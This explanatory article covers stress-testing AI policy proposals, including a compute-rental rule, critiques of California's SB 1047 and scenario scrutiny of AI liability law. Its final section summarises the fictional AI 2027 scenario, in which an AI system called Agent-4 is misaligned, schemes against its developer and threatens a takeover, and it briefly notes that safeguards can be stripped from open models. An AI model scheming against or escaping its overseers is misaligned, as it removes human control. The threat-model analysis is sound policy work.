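# Testing AI policy proposals against worst-case scenarios

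## How an AI policy is tested against a worst-case scenario

In a policy stress test, people suppose that a specified disaster or hostile act happens and work out what a proposed rule would lead to, so that they can find the point at which the rule stops working while it is still easy to rewrite. Governments stress-test many kinds of policy. *How to stress-test EU policies* (Fernandes and Heflich, 2022), from the European Parliament's research service, gives the simple example of testing whether EU law on legal migration would still function if the internet failed. Many of the harms that AI laws aim to prevent have happened rarely or never, so legislators have little experience to learn from and must reason about such cases in advance.

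*Stress-testing EU policies*, a study that Andersen, Lunkeit and colleagues completed for the European Parliament in November 2021, traces stress testing to nineteenth-century war games, in which officers moved figurines over a table to see how a battle plan would fare. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators began to require stress tests of banks, which use econometric models to estimate whether a bank's capital would survive a recession. The study cites a check by Kupiec (2020) in which three such models performed poorly on American banks in the 2008 crisis. The predicted number of failures varied widely between models, and most of the banks they marked for failure did not fail. A law is harder to model than a balance sheet, so people who stress-test legislation rely mainly on written scenarios and argument.

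### The steps of a test

Andersen and colleagues found no procedure that the EU could adopt as it stands, but a full test of an AI rule has seven steps: state the rule precisely, choose an adverse scenario, list the actors, ask what each would do given its incentives, follow events until the rule holds or fails, run the same scenario without the rule, and revise the rule.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Legislators target it because it is the most tangible ingredient of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Code and data are easy to copy unseen, whereas a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make and which sit in data centres that use a great deal of electricity. A training threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule applies to a model. Laws state it in FLOP, the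 number of arithmetic operations in the training run. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as six times the model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training, also called weights) times the word-pieces in its training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion word-pieces of data therefore takes about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which falls below a threshold of 10^26. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes the threshold as only a proxy for performance and risk. The threshold also doesn't limit what people do with a model after training. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, because anyone can download, run and alter such a model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

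Suppose a legislature is considering a rule for companies that rent out AI chips. A company must verify the identity of any customer who rents enough chips to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, keep a record, and cut the customer off if the attorney general orders it. (California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and a framework by four US senators both contained customer checks.) This wording leaves unclear whether rentals from several providers are counted together, and who the customer is when a reseller is involved. The tester has to settle such points first, because participants can otherwise fill each gap with whatever reading makes the rule work. *Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) takes this precaution by freezing the body of rules before the test starts.

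In an example scenario, a criminal group wants a model that can break into hospital networks. The list of actors should go well beyond the companies bound by the rule. It includes the attorney general's staff, who must read the records; honest customers; governments that have not adopted the rule and whose data centres compete for business; a rival state that might be glad to see the group succeed; and AI systems, if the scenario allows an AI agent to open accounts and rent servers on its own.

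A provider loses a sale with every refusal, so it will carry out the checks that the law requires and probably no more. The attorney general's office has a small staff to review a large number of records. Some honest customers will move abroad to avoid the paperwork. The criminals can split their order among five providers under five company names, rent chips in a country where the rule doesn't apply, or download an open-weight model and train it further on hacking data, which takes a small fraction of the compute.

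The tester first follows the last route, in which the group uses an open-weight model, because it is the cheapest. The group never places an order near the threshold, so no provider has reason to check anyone, the attorney general receives nothing, and the attack goes ahead. The rule fails before enforcement matters because it is never triggered. If no open-weight model is good enough, the group splits its order among providers. The rule then fails at the counting stage because each provider sees only its own share. The rule does work against a careless group that places one large order under its own name.

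The next step is to compare the result with a baseline, which is what would happen in the same scenario without the rule. Without this comparison, it is hard to tell a rule that fails to stop a disaster from one that helps to cause it. In the open-weight story, the attack happens either way, so the rule only adds some paperwork. In the order-splitting story, the criminals spend more time and money, which is a small gain. But if a good share of customers have moved to foreign providers, investigators may be worse off than with no rule, because a domestic court can no longer order those providers to hand over their logs.

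How the rule is revised depends on where it failed. The legislature could have providers pool their counts, make resellers name their customers, or put a separate duty on developers who publish the weights of capable models. It could also make the rule easier to change later. Andersen and colleagues searched EU laws for features that do this, including review clauses, emergency exceptions, expiry dates and discretion for the agencies in charge. SB 1047 had such a feature, since a state agency was to update the bill's definition of covered models starting in 2027. After any revision, the tester runs the scenario again, because the criminals would look for new ways around the new text.

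### Which scenarios are plausible enough to count

Any policy can be made to fail if the scenario is extreme enough, so the result of a test depends on which scenarios are allowed. British emergency planners have worked on this problem for years. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a "reasonable worst-case scenario" as the worst plausible version of a risk once planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. Earlier official guidance, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), also requires the scenario to be "challenging yet plausible" and based on appropriate background information. The Cabinet Office stresses that these scenarios do not predict what is most likely to happen.

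A scenario can be plausible in this sense and still be very unlikely. The register's lowest likelihood band is below 0.2%, measured over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for deliberate attacks. Its scenario for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, in which up to half the population falls ill, has a likelihood between 5% and 25%. Planners can also underestimate how severe a scenario would be. In the 2026 edition, the government raised the loss of drinking water to the top of its impact scale after further analysis showed much larger effects on essential services than it had anticipated.

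There is no record of how often AI catastrophes happen, so a workable standard is to call an outcome plausible if someone can write down a credible chain of steps leading to it from the present, in which each actor has both the means and a motive for what it does. The worst plausible outcome is then the most harmful one that meets this standard.

The pilot test by Andersen and colleagues shows why the chain of events matters. They set out to test three areas of EU policy, including the proposed AI Act, against unlikely, high-impact events. For each area, they took ten candidate events from existing collections and added a few more. The longlists included an invisibility spray and first contact with extraterrestrial intelligence. Four team members then scored each candidate from one to ten for likelihood, for impact on society, the economy and other domains, and for the need for EU action.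 They chose two events for the AI Act. The first was a large cyber-attack on critical infrastructure, described in recognisable stages: attackers spy on their targets, breach them in secret, and later cripple them. The second was a flood in which the sea covers much of the continents and large parts of the population return to farming and traditional crafts. That scenario has a cause, rising seas, and an end state, but very little in between. A legislator who learned that the AI Act would work badly in such a world would hardly know what to amend. The team looked beyond AI because Covid-19 had just disrupted policies unrelated to health, but a regional flood that knocked out data centres would have served the same purpose with a far more credible chain of events.

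### The British workshop and its grid

The most widely copied form of the exercise is a good deal lighter. The Government Office for Science, in *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), sets out a workshop for up to sixteen people that takes about two hours. It also uses the name wind-tunnelling, after the way engineers test a model aircraft in moving air. The facilitator spends twenty minutes on the scenarios, usually four of them, and ten on the policy options. The participants then split into groups, one for each scenario, and for an hour each group imagines living in its assigned world and judges every option there. In the last half-hour everyone comes together to fill in a grid, with a row for each option and a column for each scenario. Sorted by verdict, the toolkit's sample grid comes out like this:

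| | Robust in | Needs changes in | Redundant in |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | scenarios 1, 3 and 4 | scenario 2 | none |
| Second option | scenario 4 | scenarios 1 and 2 | scenario 3 |
| Third option | scenarios 2 and 3 | scenarios 1 and 4 | none |

An option that works in every scenario can go forward, and one that works in none needs revision. If an option works in only some scenarios, the team can either amend it or keep it as a contingency plan for those scenarios. No option in the sample works in every scenario. The grid weights all scenarios equally, so the participants have to decide how much the worst one should count.

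The harshest verdict is "redundant" in the toolkit but "will not work" in the blank template, the Government Office for Science's *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024). These are different findings. A subsidy for phone masts is redundant if companies have already built the masts, and it will not work if nobody can supply the equipment. A baseline run would distinguish the two cases, but none of the four steps in the British workshop includes one. The groups also do not have to list actors and trace their moves. The office calls a single workshop a "rough and ready process" and advises several rounds for a complex policy.

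The Environment Agency, the public body responsible for flood defence and pollution control in England, has used the workshop on a real plan. It had drafted a vision for the future of environmental monitoring with four statements of intent, one of them about real-time data from networked sensors. *Future of environmental monitoring* (2024) describes a two-hour session with 21 participants from the agency, the environment ministry and other government bodies. They used four scenarios that the Government Office for Science had developed for a study of future demand for wireless connections, described in its *Demand for wireless connectivity* (2023). In "Slow Progress", the adoption of technology has levelled off. In "Unmet Promises", people want advanced services that the networks cannot deliver. In "Us and Them", only people with money and skills have good connections. In "Seamless Citizen",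 good connections are available everywhere, but they have drawbacks for privacy, energy use and mental health.

The participants worked in four groups, and each group judged two statements against two scenarios. There were four statements and four scenarios, so the four groups could cover all sixteen pairings once, and each verdict presumably came from one group of about five people. For each pairing, the group noted what would help the statement succeed, what would obstruct it and what events might force a change. They then marked the pairing green if the statement was robust, yellow if it needed modifying or red if it was redundant. The agency used these verdicts to decide which statements to prioritise for implementation and which for amendment.

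The exercise affected the order of work. How much it improved the plan is harder to judge, because the agency's account includes a sample grid but not the actual verdicts, and the Government Office for Science concedes that it is hard to prove afterwards that a result came from this kind of work. None of the four scenarios includes an attacker, whereas a worst-case test of networked sensors would start with someone falsifying the readings during a flood.

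### The pull towards a favourable verdict

Participants tend to confirm the policy that they already favour. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which has workshop participants ask what might "break" the policy, lists confirmation bias as the method's limitation. The Government Office for Science warns facilitators about groupthink and defensiveness. It also recommends inviting the people responsible for the policy. They know it best, but their presence adds to the difficulty because they have the most to lose if the policy is judged badly.

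Practitioners have several ways to keep the test fair. The Government Office for Science's *Policy Stress-testing* (2024) tells facilitators to remind groups not to change the scenario to make a policy work better. Andersen and colleagues report that Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures uses a "pre-mortem", in which participants assume that the policy has already failed and explain why. Panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies review the British risk register. *Stress-testing university AI governance* replaces the group's overall impression with explicit criteria and fixed decision rules, so that an outsider can check each verdict against the evidence. These methods all restrain the people who judge the policy more than the person who picks the scenario. An opponent of the policy can cheat as easily as its sponsor, by picking a scenario in which the policy is certain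 to fail.

### How the method differs from its neighbours

A stress tester assumes that an event happens and works out what the rule would do, while a forecaster estimates how likely the event is. The Government Office for Science adds that most forecasting models project past trends by assuming that the system keeps working the same way, and that they become less reliable as the system changes. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) similarly argues that computer simulations of AI regulation are valuable for exposing unintended consequences and adaptive responses rather than for prediction. An event's low probability therefore doesn't refute a finding that a rule would fail, though it does affect how much anyone should spend to fix the rule.

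Scenario planning produces the scenarios that a policy is tested against. The Government Office for Science treats it as a separate tool from wind-tunnelling, which is the test itself, and DPMC advises against wind-tunnelling until a set of scenarios exists. A team can write excellent scenarios and never test a policy against them. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) describes scenarios as narratives of plausible futures and lists evaluating policy proposals as one of their uses. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a variant called scenario scrutiny, in which a proposal's supporters must write a concrete, plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better.

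In AI companies, red-teaming usually means attacking a model to find out whether it will produce something dangerous. A policy stress test also takes an adversary's point of view, but it examines a rule instead of a model. Its evidence is weaker because policy testers can only reason about how a prosecutor or a foreign ministry would behave, whereas a red team can observe what the model does.

Analysts can also examine a proposal without a scenario. Narayanan and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined five US proposals from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's account of its own safety practices, a plan by three civil society groups, a paper by 24 scholars, SB 1047 and the senators' framework. They broke each one down into why, what, who and how to govern, then looked for the conditions it needs to work. They asked which risks matter and who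 should oversee them, whether the actors who receive tasks can carry them out, and whether the tools would achieve the goal. Four of the five proposals assumed that government has the talent for technical work such as setting standards, and four assumed that outside auditors exist with the capacity and access to audit AI systems. They cite research that casts doubt on the auditors, some of whom lack independence.

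An advantage of this approach is that people who disagree about the future can still agree on what a proposal assumes. But Narayanan and colleagues left out the question of when to govern, because the proposals rarely discussed the order of events, and also set aside a fuller analysis of how assumptions fail together. A scenario writer has to address both. For instance, SB 1047 was the only one of the five proposals to assume that a developer can shut a model down completely. To test that assumption, a scenario writer has to pick a day on which copies of the model are already running on other people's machines, and work out what the developer, the attorney general and the holders of those copies would do next.

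## California's SB 1047 tested against a hostile prosecutor

In August 2024 Neil Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist who had held a senior post at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), tested California's SB 1047 by imagining officials who would misuse it. In most scenarios about AI laws, the adversary is a criminal, a careless company or a rival state, and the officials who enforce the law try to stop the harm.

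### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, to fine-tune (further train) a covered model.

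The developer's duties centred on "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that, with little human supervision, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. A last clause added other grave harms of "comparable severity".

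Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests for critical harm. Before release, it had to assess the model, take reasonable care to install safeguards, and withhold the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to publish a redacted copy of its protocol, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. The attorney general could sue developers that broke these rules.

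Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The legislature passed a successor, SB 53, in 2025.

### Why the enforcer is the adversary

*Red Teaming AI Legislation* (Chilson, 2024) starts from public choice theory, which explains officials' actions by their incentives. Legislators gain from passing a law and have little to do with it afterwards. Prosecutors gain from winning cases, especially against large companies. They can win by convincing a court or by filing a case that won't end until they have moved to another job, but most often they win by getting the defendant to settle. Companies settle even when they believe the law is on their side, because litigation is expensive, and then no judge rules on whether the prosecutor read the law correctly.

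Chilson had seen this at the FTC. Since 1938 the commission has enforced a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which is about as general as "reasonable care" in SB 1047, and it settles the overwhelming majority of these cases. A settlement usually includes a consent order that binds the company to conditions for twenty years. Facebook was already under such an order when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica misused data from about 50 million Facebook profiles. The FTC could therefore allege procedural failures, such as poor vetting of outside parties. Facebook paid $5 billion, although Chilson sees no evidence that any user was injured. He thought SB 1047, with its audits, reports and record-keeping, resembled a consent order for a whole industry that had not yet broken any law.

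Chilson had opposed the bill from the start and considered its supporters' motives misguided, so he had a strong incentive to pick scenarios in which it would do badly. But he ties most of his steps to particular clauses, which anyone can check.

### A faulty update and a prosecutor who wants a case

In the first story, set in 2030, a security company sends out an update that stops millions of Californian computers from booting, including those of airlines and the electricity company PG&E. The update causes $400 million in damage, and one woman suffers severe kidney damage because her home dialysis machine fails. The company had checked the update with a small subcontractor's code-testing tool, which relies partly on a covered model. Neither the tool nor the company's other checks detected the fault.

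Chilson's prosecutor sues the model's developer, which is rich and famous, because the security company didn't train the model and the subcontractor has little money. Chilson thinks the bill might reach the subcontractor if it had fine-tuned the model. Under the final text, however, a company that spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning has no duties as a developer, as Nathan Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors. The model's developer is therefore probably the only company in the story that this prosecutor could sue under SB 1047.

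Next, the prosecutor reads the developer's files, which the bill would have allowed. SB 1047 entitled the attorney general to the full protocol and audit report on request, whereas an ordinary plaintiff has to file a plausible complaint before getting the other side's documents. The prosecutor could easily find any gap between what the company promised and what it did.

The prosecutor then argues that $400 million of damage falls under the "comparable severity" clause, although the definition starts at $500 million. A judge could accept or reject this argument. The clause is loosely worded, and another section requires courts to construe the act liberally. But the bill adjusts its dollar amounts for inflation every year from 2026, which Chilson leaves out. At 3% a year, the threshold would be about $580 million by 2030, and the damage would be 69% of it instead of 80%. The clause also covers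 only grave harms to "public safety and security", and much of the damage in this scenario would be business losses.

The prosecutor may not need this argument. The text that the California Legislature passed allows a civil penalty for any violation that causes bodily harm or harm to property, with no minimum amount. If the dialysis patient had been injured because the developer ignored part of its own protocol, the prosecutor could seek a penalty without showing that a critical harm had occurred. These are broader grounds for suing than Chilson found, and broader than some defenders of the bill realised. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) said that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred.

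Causation is a much bigger obstacle for the prosecutor. The definition of critical harm excludes harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to that software's ability to cause it. Chilson thinks this exclusion doesn't apply, because the model arguably contributed to the failure of the system as a whole. But the model didn't create the fault, and the update would have disabled the same computers if nobody had run the tool. The prosecutor could reply that the company released the update because the tool had passed it. A court would more likely treat the model as one of several safeguards that didn't work, in which case the causation argument fails. The injury argument has the same weakness, since the violation itself must cause the harm.

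The prosecutor must also show a lack of reasonable care. In Chilson's story the developer has followed every required process, so the prosecutor argues that the disaster itself proves carelessness. The bill lists four things for a court to consider, all concerning the developer's conduct: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compares with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. The list isn't exclusive, so the prosecutor can still cite the damage, but a developer with a good protocol would have a strong defence. Chilson concedes that the developer could win under the final wording.

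The case would therefore probably fail in court, but a developer facing years of document requests and bad publicity might prefer to settle first. The maximum penalty for a first violation is modest, at 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million. The attorney general could also ask for damages, punitive damages and legal fees, which the bill doesn't cap. Penalties would go into a special state fund for law enforcement, which if anything adds to the incentive Chilson describes.

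Without SB 1047, the patient could still sue for her injury, but businesses that had only lost money would find it harder to sue. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) pointed out in a letter to Wiener that contracts govern most use of software, and that California courts then often bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. The bill would have brought in a public prosecutor who already had the documents, in a dispute that would otherwise mostly involve the security company and its customers. Chilson's warning about settlements is consistent with the bill's text, but his prediction that prosecutors would pursue developers regardless of the facts rests mainly on his experience at the FTC.

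### An official who wants to stop AI development

In Chilson's other scenario, there is no disaster, but people who want to halt all new models take charge of the Government Operations Agency. Under SB 1047, the agency would set the compute thresholds, issue safety guidance and write rules for auditors.

Early versions of the bill required developers to certify a model's safety to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, before training it. A hostile official could have insisted that training wait until the division accepted the certificate. In the final version, developers send their safety protocol to the attorney general but don't need approval. Chilson suspects that an aggressive agency could still talk the few companies involved into waiting for permission. It would have to rely on informal pressure, because the bill gives it no power to refuse.

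The agency can't sue anyone either. Only the attorney general can, and Californians elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so the hostile officials need an attorney general who is their ally. That ally could start an investigation as soon as a protocol arrived and ask a court to stop the training. The bill limits penalties against developers to violations that cause harm or pose an imminent risk, but it doesn't limit injunctions this way. Calvin replies that existing California law allows an injunction only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. If judges apply that standard properly, the developer loses time and money to the investigation but can keep training.

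The agency might also issue guidance that reasonable care rules out open-weight releases, though developers would only have to "consider" it. The bill's campaign made a similar point about federal testing guidance in *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to House Democrats. Andreessen Horowitz objected that courts and regulators often use non-binding guidelines as a sign of what is reasonable. Both points are fair, since a developer could lawfully decline to follow the guidance, but a prosecutor might later use that against the developer.

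A further obstacle, which Chilson doesn't discuss, is that the Board of Frontier Models would have to approve all guidance and regulations before they took effect. The board would have nine members, including one from the open-source community and one from the AI industry. It would probably stop a rogue agency, but it would be less effective against a governor who shared the agency's aims, because the governor would appoint five of the members and could dismiss them at will, although the Senate would have to confirm their replacements. Chilson also fears that the agency might bring back discarded parts of the bill through its binding rules for auditors, but those rules would need the board's approval too.

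Lowering the compute threshold would have limited effect, because a model would still have to cost more than $100 million to be covered. Only new legislation could change that figure, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) stressed. Chilson imagines officials reading the dollar amount broadly. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* identified a more practical form of harassment, in which a regulator goes through the finances of companies that claim to be below the limit, on the grounds that the cost of a training run is often unclear. An official friendly to the industry could instead raise the compute threshold until hardly any model was covered, a possibility the bill's opponents had little reason to test.

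The whistleblower rules would be more useful to a hostile attorney general. Chilson mentions in passing that officials could cultivate informants inside AI companies. The final text protects employees who report a dangerous model even if their employer has broken no law, and it lets the attorney general publish a complaint when that serves the public interest. A hostile attorney general could damage a company's reputation by publishing complaints without filing a case, but stopping development entirely would require a willing judge or a new law.

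### The worst case the supporters had in mind

The bill's supporters were worried about what the models could do. Senator Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), written to a member of Congress, named new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system.

Suppose a group wants to build a pathogen using a new covered model. If the developer's tests show that the model could help, the developer has to add adequate safeguards or withhold the model. The largest companies had already promised the White House to run such tests, but they could abandon a voluntary promise under pressure from competitors. If a developer skips the tests to release sooner, an employee can report this to the attorney general. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) explains that existing law mainly protects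 whistleblowers who report violations of state law, so the bill would have protected this employee much better.

The attorney general could not penalize a developer for skipping its safety tests until the omission hurt someone or created an imminent risk, although a cloud company that failed to record a customer's identity could owe up to $50,000 immediately. The attorney general could ask for an injunction before then, but would have to persuade a judge, without test results, that the danger was real. Brookings judged that this limit on enforcement, which the AI company Anthropic had requested, significantly weakened the bill's protection.

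The bill does even less if the developer has published the weights. The shutdown duty applies only to copies the developer controls, and Brookings notes that people can remove the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The bill's effect then depends on the decision to release the weights, which a developer might reconsider if a jury could later find it unreasonable.

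The group could also use a smaller model. One of Newsom's main objections in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) was that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". A model trained cheaply on biological data would not trigger the bill's testing duties. Newsom's message did not raise the danger of a hostile prosecutor.

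Existing law deals mostly with the attackers. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that federal law already makes it a crime to create biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks, so the police could arrest the group if they found it in time. Victims' families could sue the developer for negligence afterwards. Neither criminal law nor negligence law specifically requires a developer to test, before release, whether its model would help such a group. SB 1047 would have improved on this for the largest models, mainly through its tests, audits and protection for employees. Chilson argued in 2024 that there was no evidence that models above the compute threshold posed a special risk that ordinary liability and consumer law didn't already constrain.

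### The charge of overreach and the August amendments

Wiener had answered the charge of overreach before Chilson wrote. The start-up investor Y Combinator had claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, because an earlier version of the bill made them certify compliance under penalty of perjury. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) replied that perjury requires a deliberate lie. He added that the bill required no licence and was far narrower than existing liability law, under which anyone harmed by a model can sue. Brookings noted that courts have applied the standard of reasonable care for hundreds of years.

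These are good answers about how a fair court would apply the bill, but they help less against Chilson's prosecutor, who gets what he wants before any court rules. Brookings itself mentions warnings that an ambitious prosecutor could have abused the perjury clause.

Wiener then removed much of what critics had attacked. The amendments of 15 August 2024 cut the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty, replaced "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with "reasonable care", and stopped naming shutdown or deletion of a model as remedies. By then the bill had also lost the division's fees and a "similar performance" test that could have reached much smaller developers. Chilson welcomed the changes but complained that supporters had dismissed the concerns they addressed as fanciful. Brookings thought opponents' misrepresentations had probably helped bring about some of the changes.

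Critics and supporters disagreed about the value of changes such as the limit on penalties because they tested the bill against different worst cases. The critics' worst case was an attorney general with too much power, and the supporters' was one with too little. The limit helps in Chilson's second scenario, because an official who wants to stop AI can no longer fine a developer over a flaw in its paperwork, but it hurts in Wiener's, because a reckless developer can release an untested model and face no penalty until people are in danger.

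Different wording might have worked better in both scenarios. Small fixed fines for easily verified omissions, such as a missing audit or an unpublished protocol, would put pressure on a reckless developer early and leave a hostile prosecutor little to interpret. The "comparable severity" clause is harder to fix. Deleting it would remove the argument Chilson's prosecutor uses, but a catastrophe outside the listed categories would no longer count as a critical harm.

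## Liability law and "beating China" tested against a fast AI takeoff

Chilson imagined prosecutors and companies arguing for years over what SB 1047 meant. The AI Futures Project is concerned with a takeoff, a period of rapid progress in which AI systems do most AI research. A takeoff could begin and end before a single lawsuit reached trial. In October 2025 the group argued in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that many proposals for this period fail when their supporters try to write the story that scenario scrutiny requires.

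### What the writer has to do

The writer starts from the present and asks "what happens next?" after each event until the policy has either solved the problem or clearly failed. At each step, the writer also checks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests, given its own limits and what the others are doing. This is similar to a Nash equilibrium in game theory, in which no player can do better by changing only its own move.

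Suppose that in a scenario, two countries promise to stop training frontier models and both keep the promise. If either could train a model in secret, gain a military advantage and probably not get caught, the scenario isn't in equilibrium. The writer has to let one of them cheat or explain what stops it. Real actors sometimes miss their best move because they are ignorant or can't coordinate, and the AI Futures Project allows for this as long as the writer gives the reason. It also suggests changing the assumptions to see what fails. For example, the head of the leading AI company might secretly want to be a dictator, or progress might be slow enough for China to build its own chip industry.

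The group compares this to planning an invasion, where a general is expected to name the beach, the date and the likely counterattack, not just say "land everyone and drive for the capital." It also compares a scenario to the blueprint a construction firm submits with its bid. The blueprint isn't enough to win the contract, but it lets the client reject unrealistic bids early. A good scenario is likewise only a minimum requirement for a policy.

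According to the AI Futures Project, this exercise can expose six weaknesses in a proposal, including the following four. The proposal may be an "applause light", an appeal to values that nobody opposes. For example, someone who calls for democratic, multinational development of AGI may find, when they try to write the story, that they have no plan for it. The proposal may rest on a bad analogy, such as retraining workers because people displaced by earlier machines found new kinds of jobs. Its supporters may never have examined what would happen if it succeeded, which is the group's complaint about "beat China". They may also assume, without giving a reason, that someone will ignore an incentive, for instance that countries racing towards AGI will sign a safety agreement and not look for ways out of it.

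The group found the fifth weakness, inconsistency, in its own work. In a draft of the scenario that became *AI 2040*, the US and China agreed to pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers, but much of the technology for checking compliance didn't exist yet. The writers added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology. The last weakness is that a policy can miss the important part of the problem, and the group's example is liability.

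### Strict liability and a two-month lead

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The idea is appealing after the arguments over SB 1047 because nobody has to prove that a developer was careless. A developer that expects to pay for all the damage should keep adding safeguards as long as each dollar spent prevents more than a dollar of expected damage, and no regulator has to know which safeguards are best.

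The group tests the idea against *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025 with Daniel Kokotajlo as lead author. In September 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they produce a year's worth of improvements in AI algorithms every week. OpenBrain has not released Agent-4 to the public and can't tell whether it is aligned, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developers intended. This is because training rewarded answers that only looked honest as well as answers that were honest. The reader learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and willing to scheme against the company. A Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind.

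OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4 and risk losing control of it, or shut it down and give up the research workforce that keeps it ahead. Suppose Congress passed a strict liability law in 2026. The law would add an expected cost to continuing, roughly equal to the chance of a disaster, times the chance that a court could still collect damages afterwards, times the amount the company could pay. If OpenBrain is worth $2.5 trillion, its board puts the chance of disaster at 10%, and courts are certain to survive, the expected payment is $250 billion, which would worry any board.

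But in a disaster where AI systems take control, there may be no court left to award damages. If the chance of collecting is 1%, the expected payment drops to $2.5 billion, or 0.1% of the company's value. The directors would lose everything in such a disaster with or without the law, so a claim for damages won't stop them if that prospect doesn't.

Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026), an opinion article, makes the general point that liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards. It still supports liability for AI developers, combined with licensing and independent tests before release.

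The other actors don't help. DeepCent is outside the reach of an American law and gains if OpenBrain stops. Nobody outside OpenBrain can sue over Agent-4 yet, because it hasn't harmed them. The White House believes it must keep ahead of China and has a contingency plan to take other companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. With that much support, OpenBrain could reasonably expect Congress or the president to shield it if lawsuits began to slow it down. So the law fails at the decisive moment, because nothing triggers it until it is too late.

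The AI Futures Project accepts that liability might have prevented some risky releases earlier, and *AI 2027* describes a plausible example. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases a cheaper model, Agent-3-mini. A week earlier, an outside evaluator had trained the model further on public data about biological weapons and found that it gave amateurs alarmingly good instructions. The safeguards hold while the model runs on OpenBrain's own servers, so the main danger is theft of the weights. Strict liability would give OpenBrain a reason to delay the release or guard the weights better, at least where the courts would still function after an attack.

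Strict liability might also encourage companies to keep their best models in-house, where the models can speed up research without injuring customers who might sue. The dangerous system in *AI 2027* is one the company keeps in-house. Strict liability therefore probably makes July 2027 safer than it would be without the law, but could make September slightly worse.

Opponents of liability might say that it would slow OpenBrain down and let DeepCent take the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that AI safety measures affect the race too little to matter, and could even help America. That seems right for strict liability in this scenario, but the reason is a weakness in the law. It would barely slow OpenBrain in September because it hardly affects what OpenBrain does.

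### What the winner does with a year

Many American AI strategies aim to reach AGI before China does. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asked supporters of this goal to suppose that the US had won by a year, or two at most, and to say what they would do next.

In Gwern's story, the US shows off its AGI, and Xi Jinping, furious at having misjudged the situation, declares a national emergency. China now knows that AGI is possible. It can copy or steal much of the method, and it expects to have its own in a year. The US has millions of AGIs and twelve months to use them. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, or persuade the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and then bomb Chinese sites. It could buy China off by licensing the technology to it. It could also do nothing and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10%.

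Each of these options leaves the US with a problem afterwards. Hacking or bombing would have to stop the Chinese programme for good, and China has nuclear weapons. A licence gives away the lead that the US raced to get. If the US does nothing, it is back in a race after a year, against a rival that is far more alarmed than before.

Gwern also rejects the reply that the AGIs will think of something. Better advice doesn't help if the country's leaders refuse to carry out the only plans that would work. The precedent is the atomic bomb. Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have faced the question once it was obvious that Germany and Japan had no serious rival project, since an American bomb was certain to make the Soviet Union want one. The mathematician John von Neumann's answer was to attack Moscow at once. This could in theory have preserved the American monopoly, but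 the US was never going to do it.

Some supporters of a larger American lead say what they would use it for. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the lead to have more time to manage the risks and more leverage in international negotiations. Marsh's guest post for the AI Futures Project, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, gives a more detailed plan to "burn the lead". The US government would build a lead of at least a year, develop the most capable AI that people can still control, and spend the year using it for alignment research. It would work with companies that cooperate and sabotage projects that don't, including Chinese ones.

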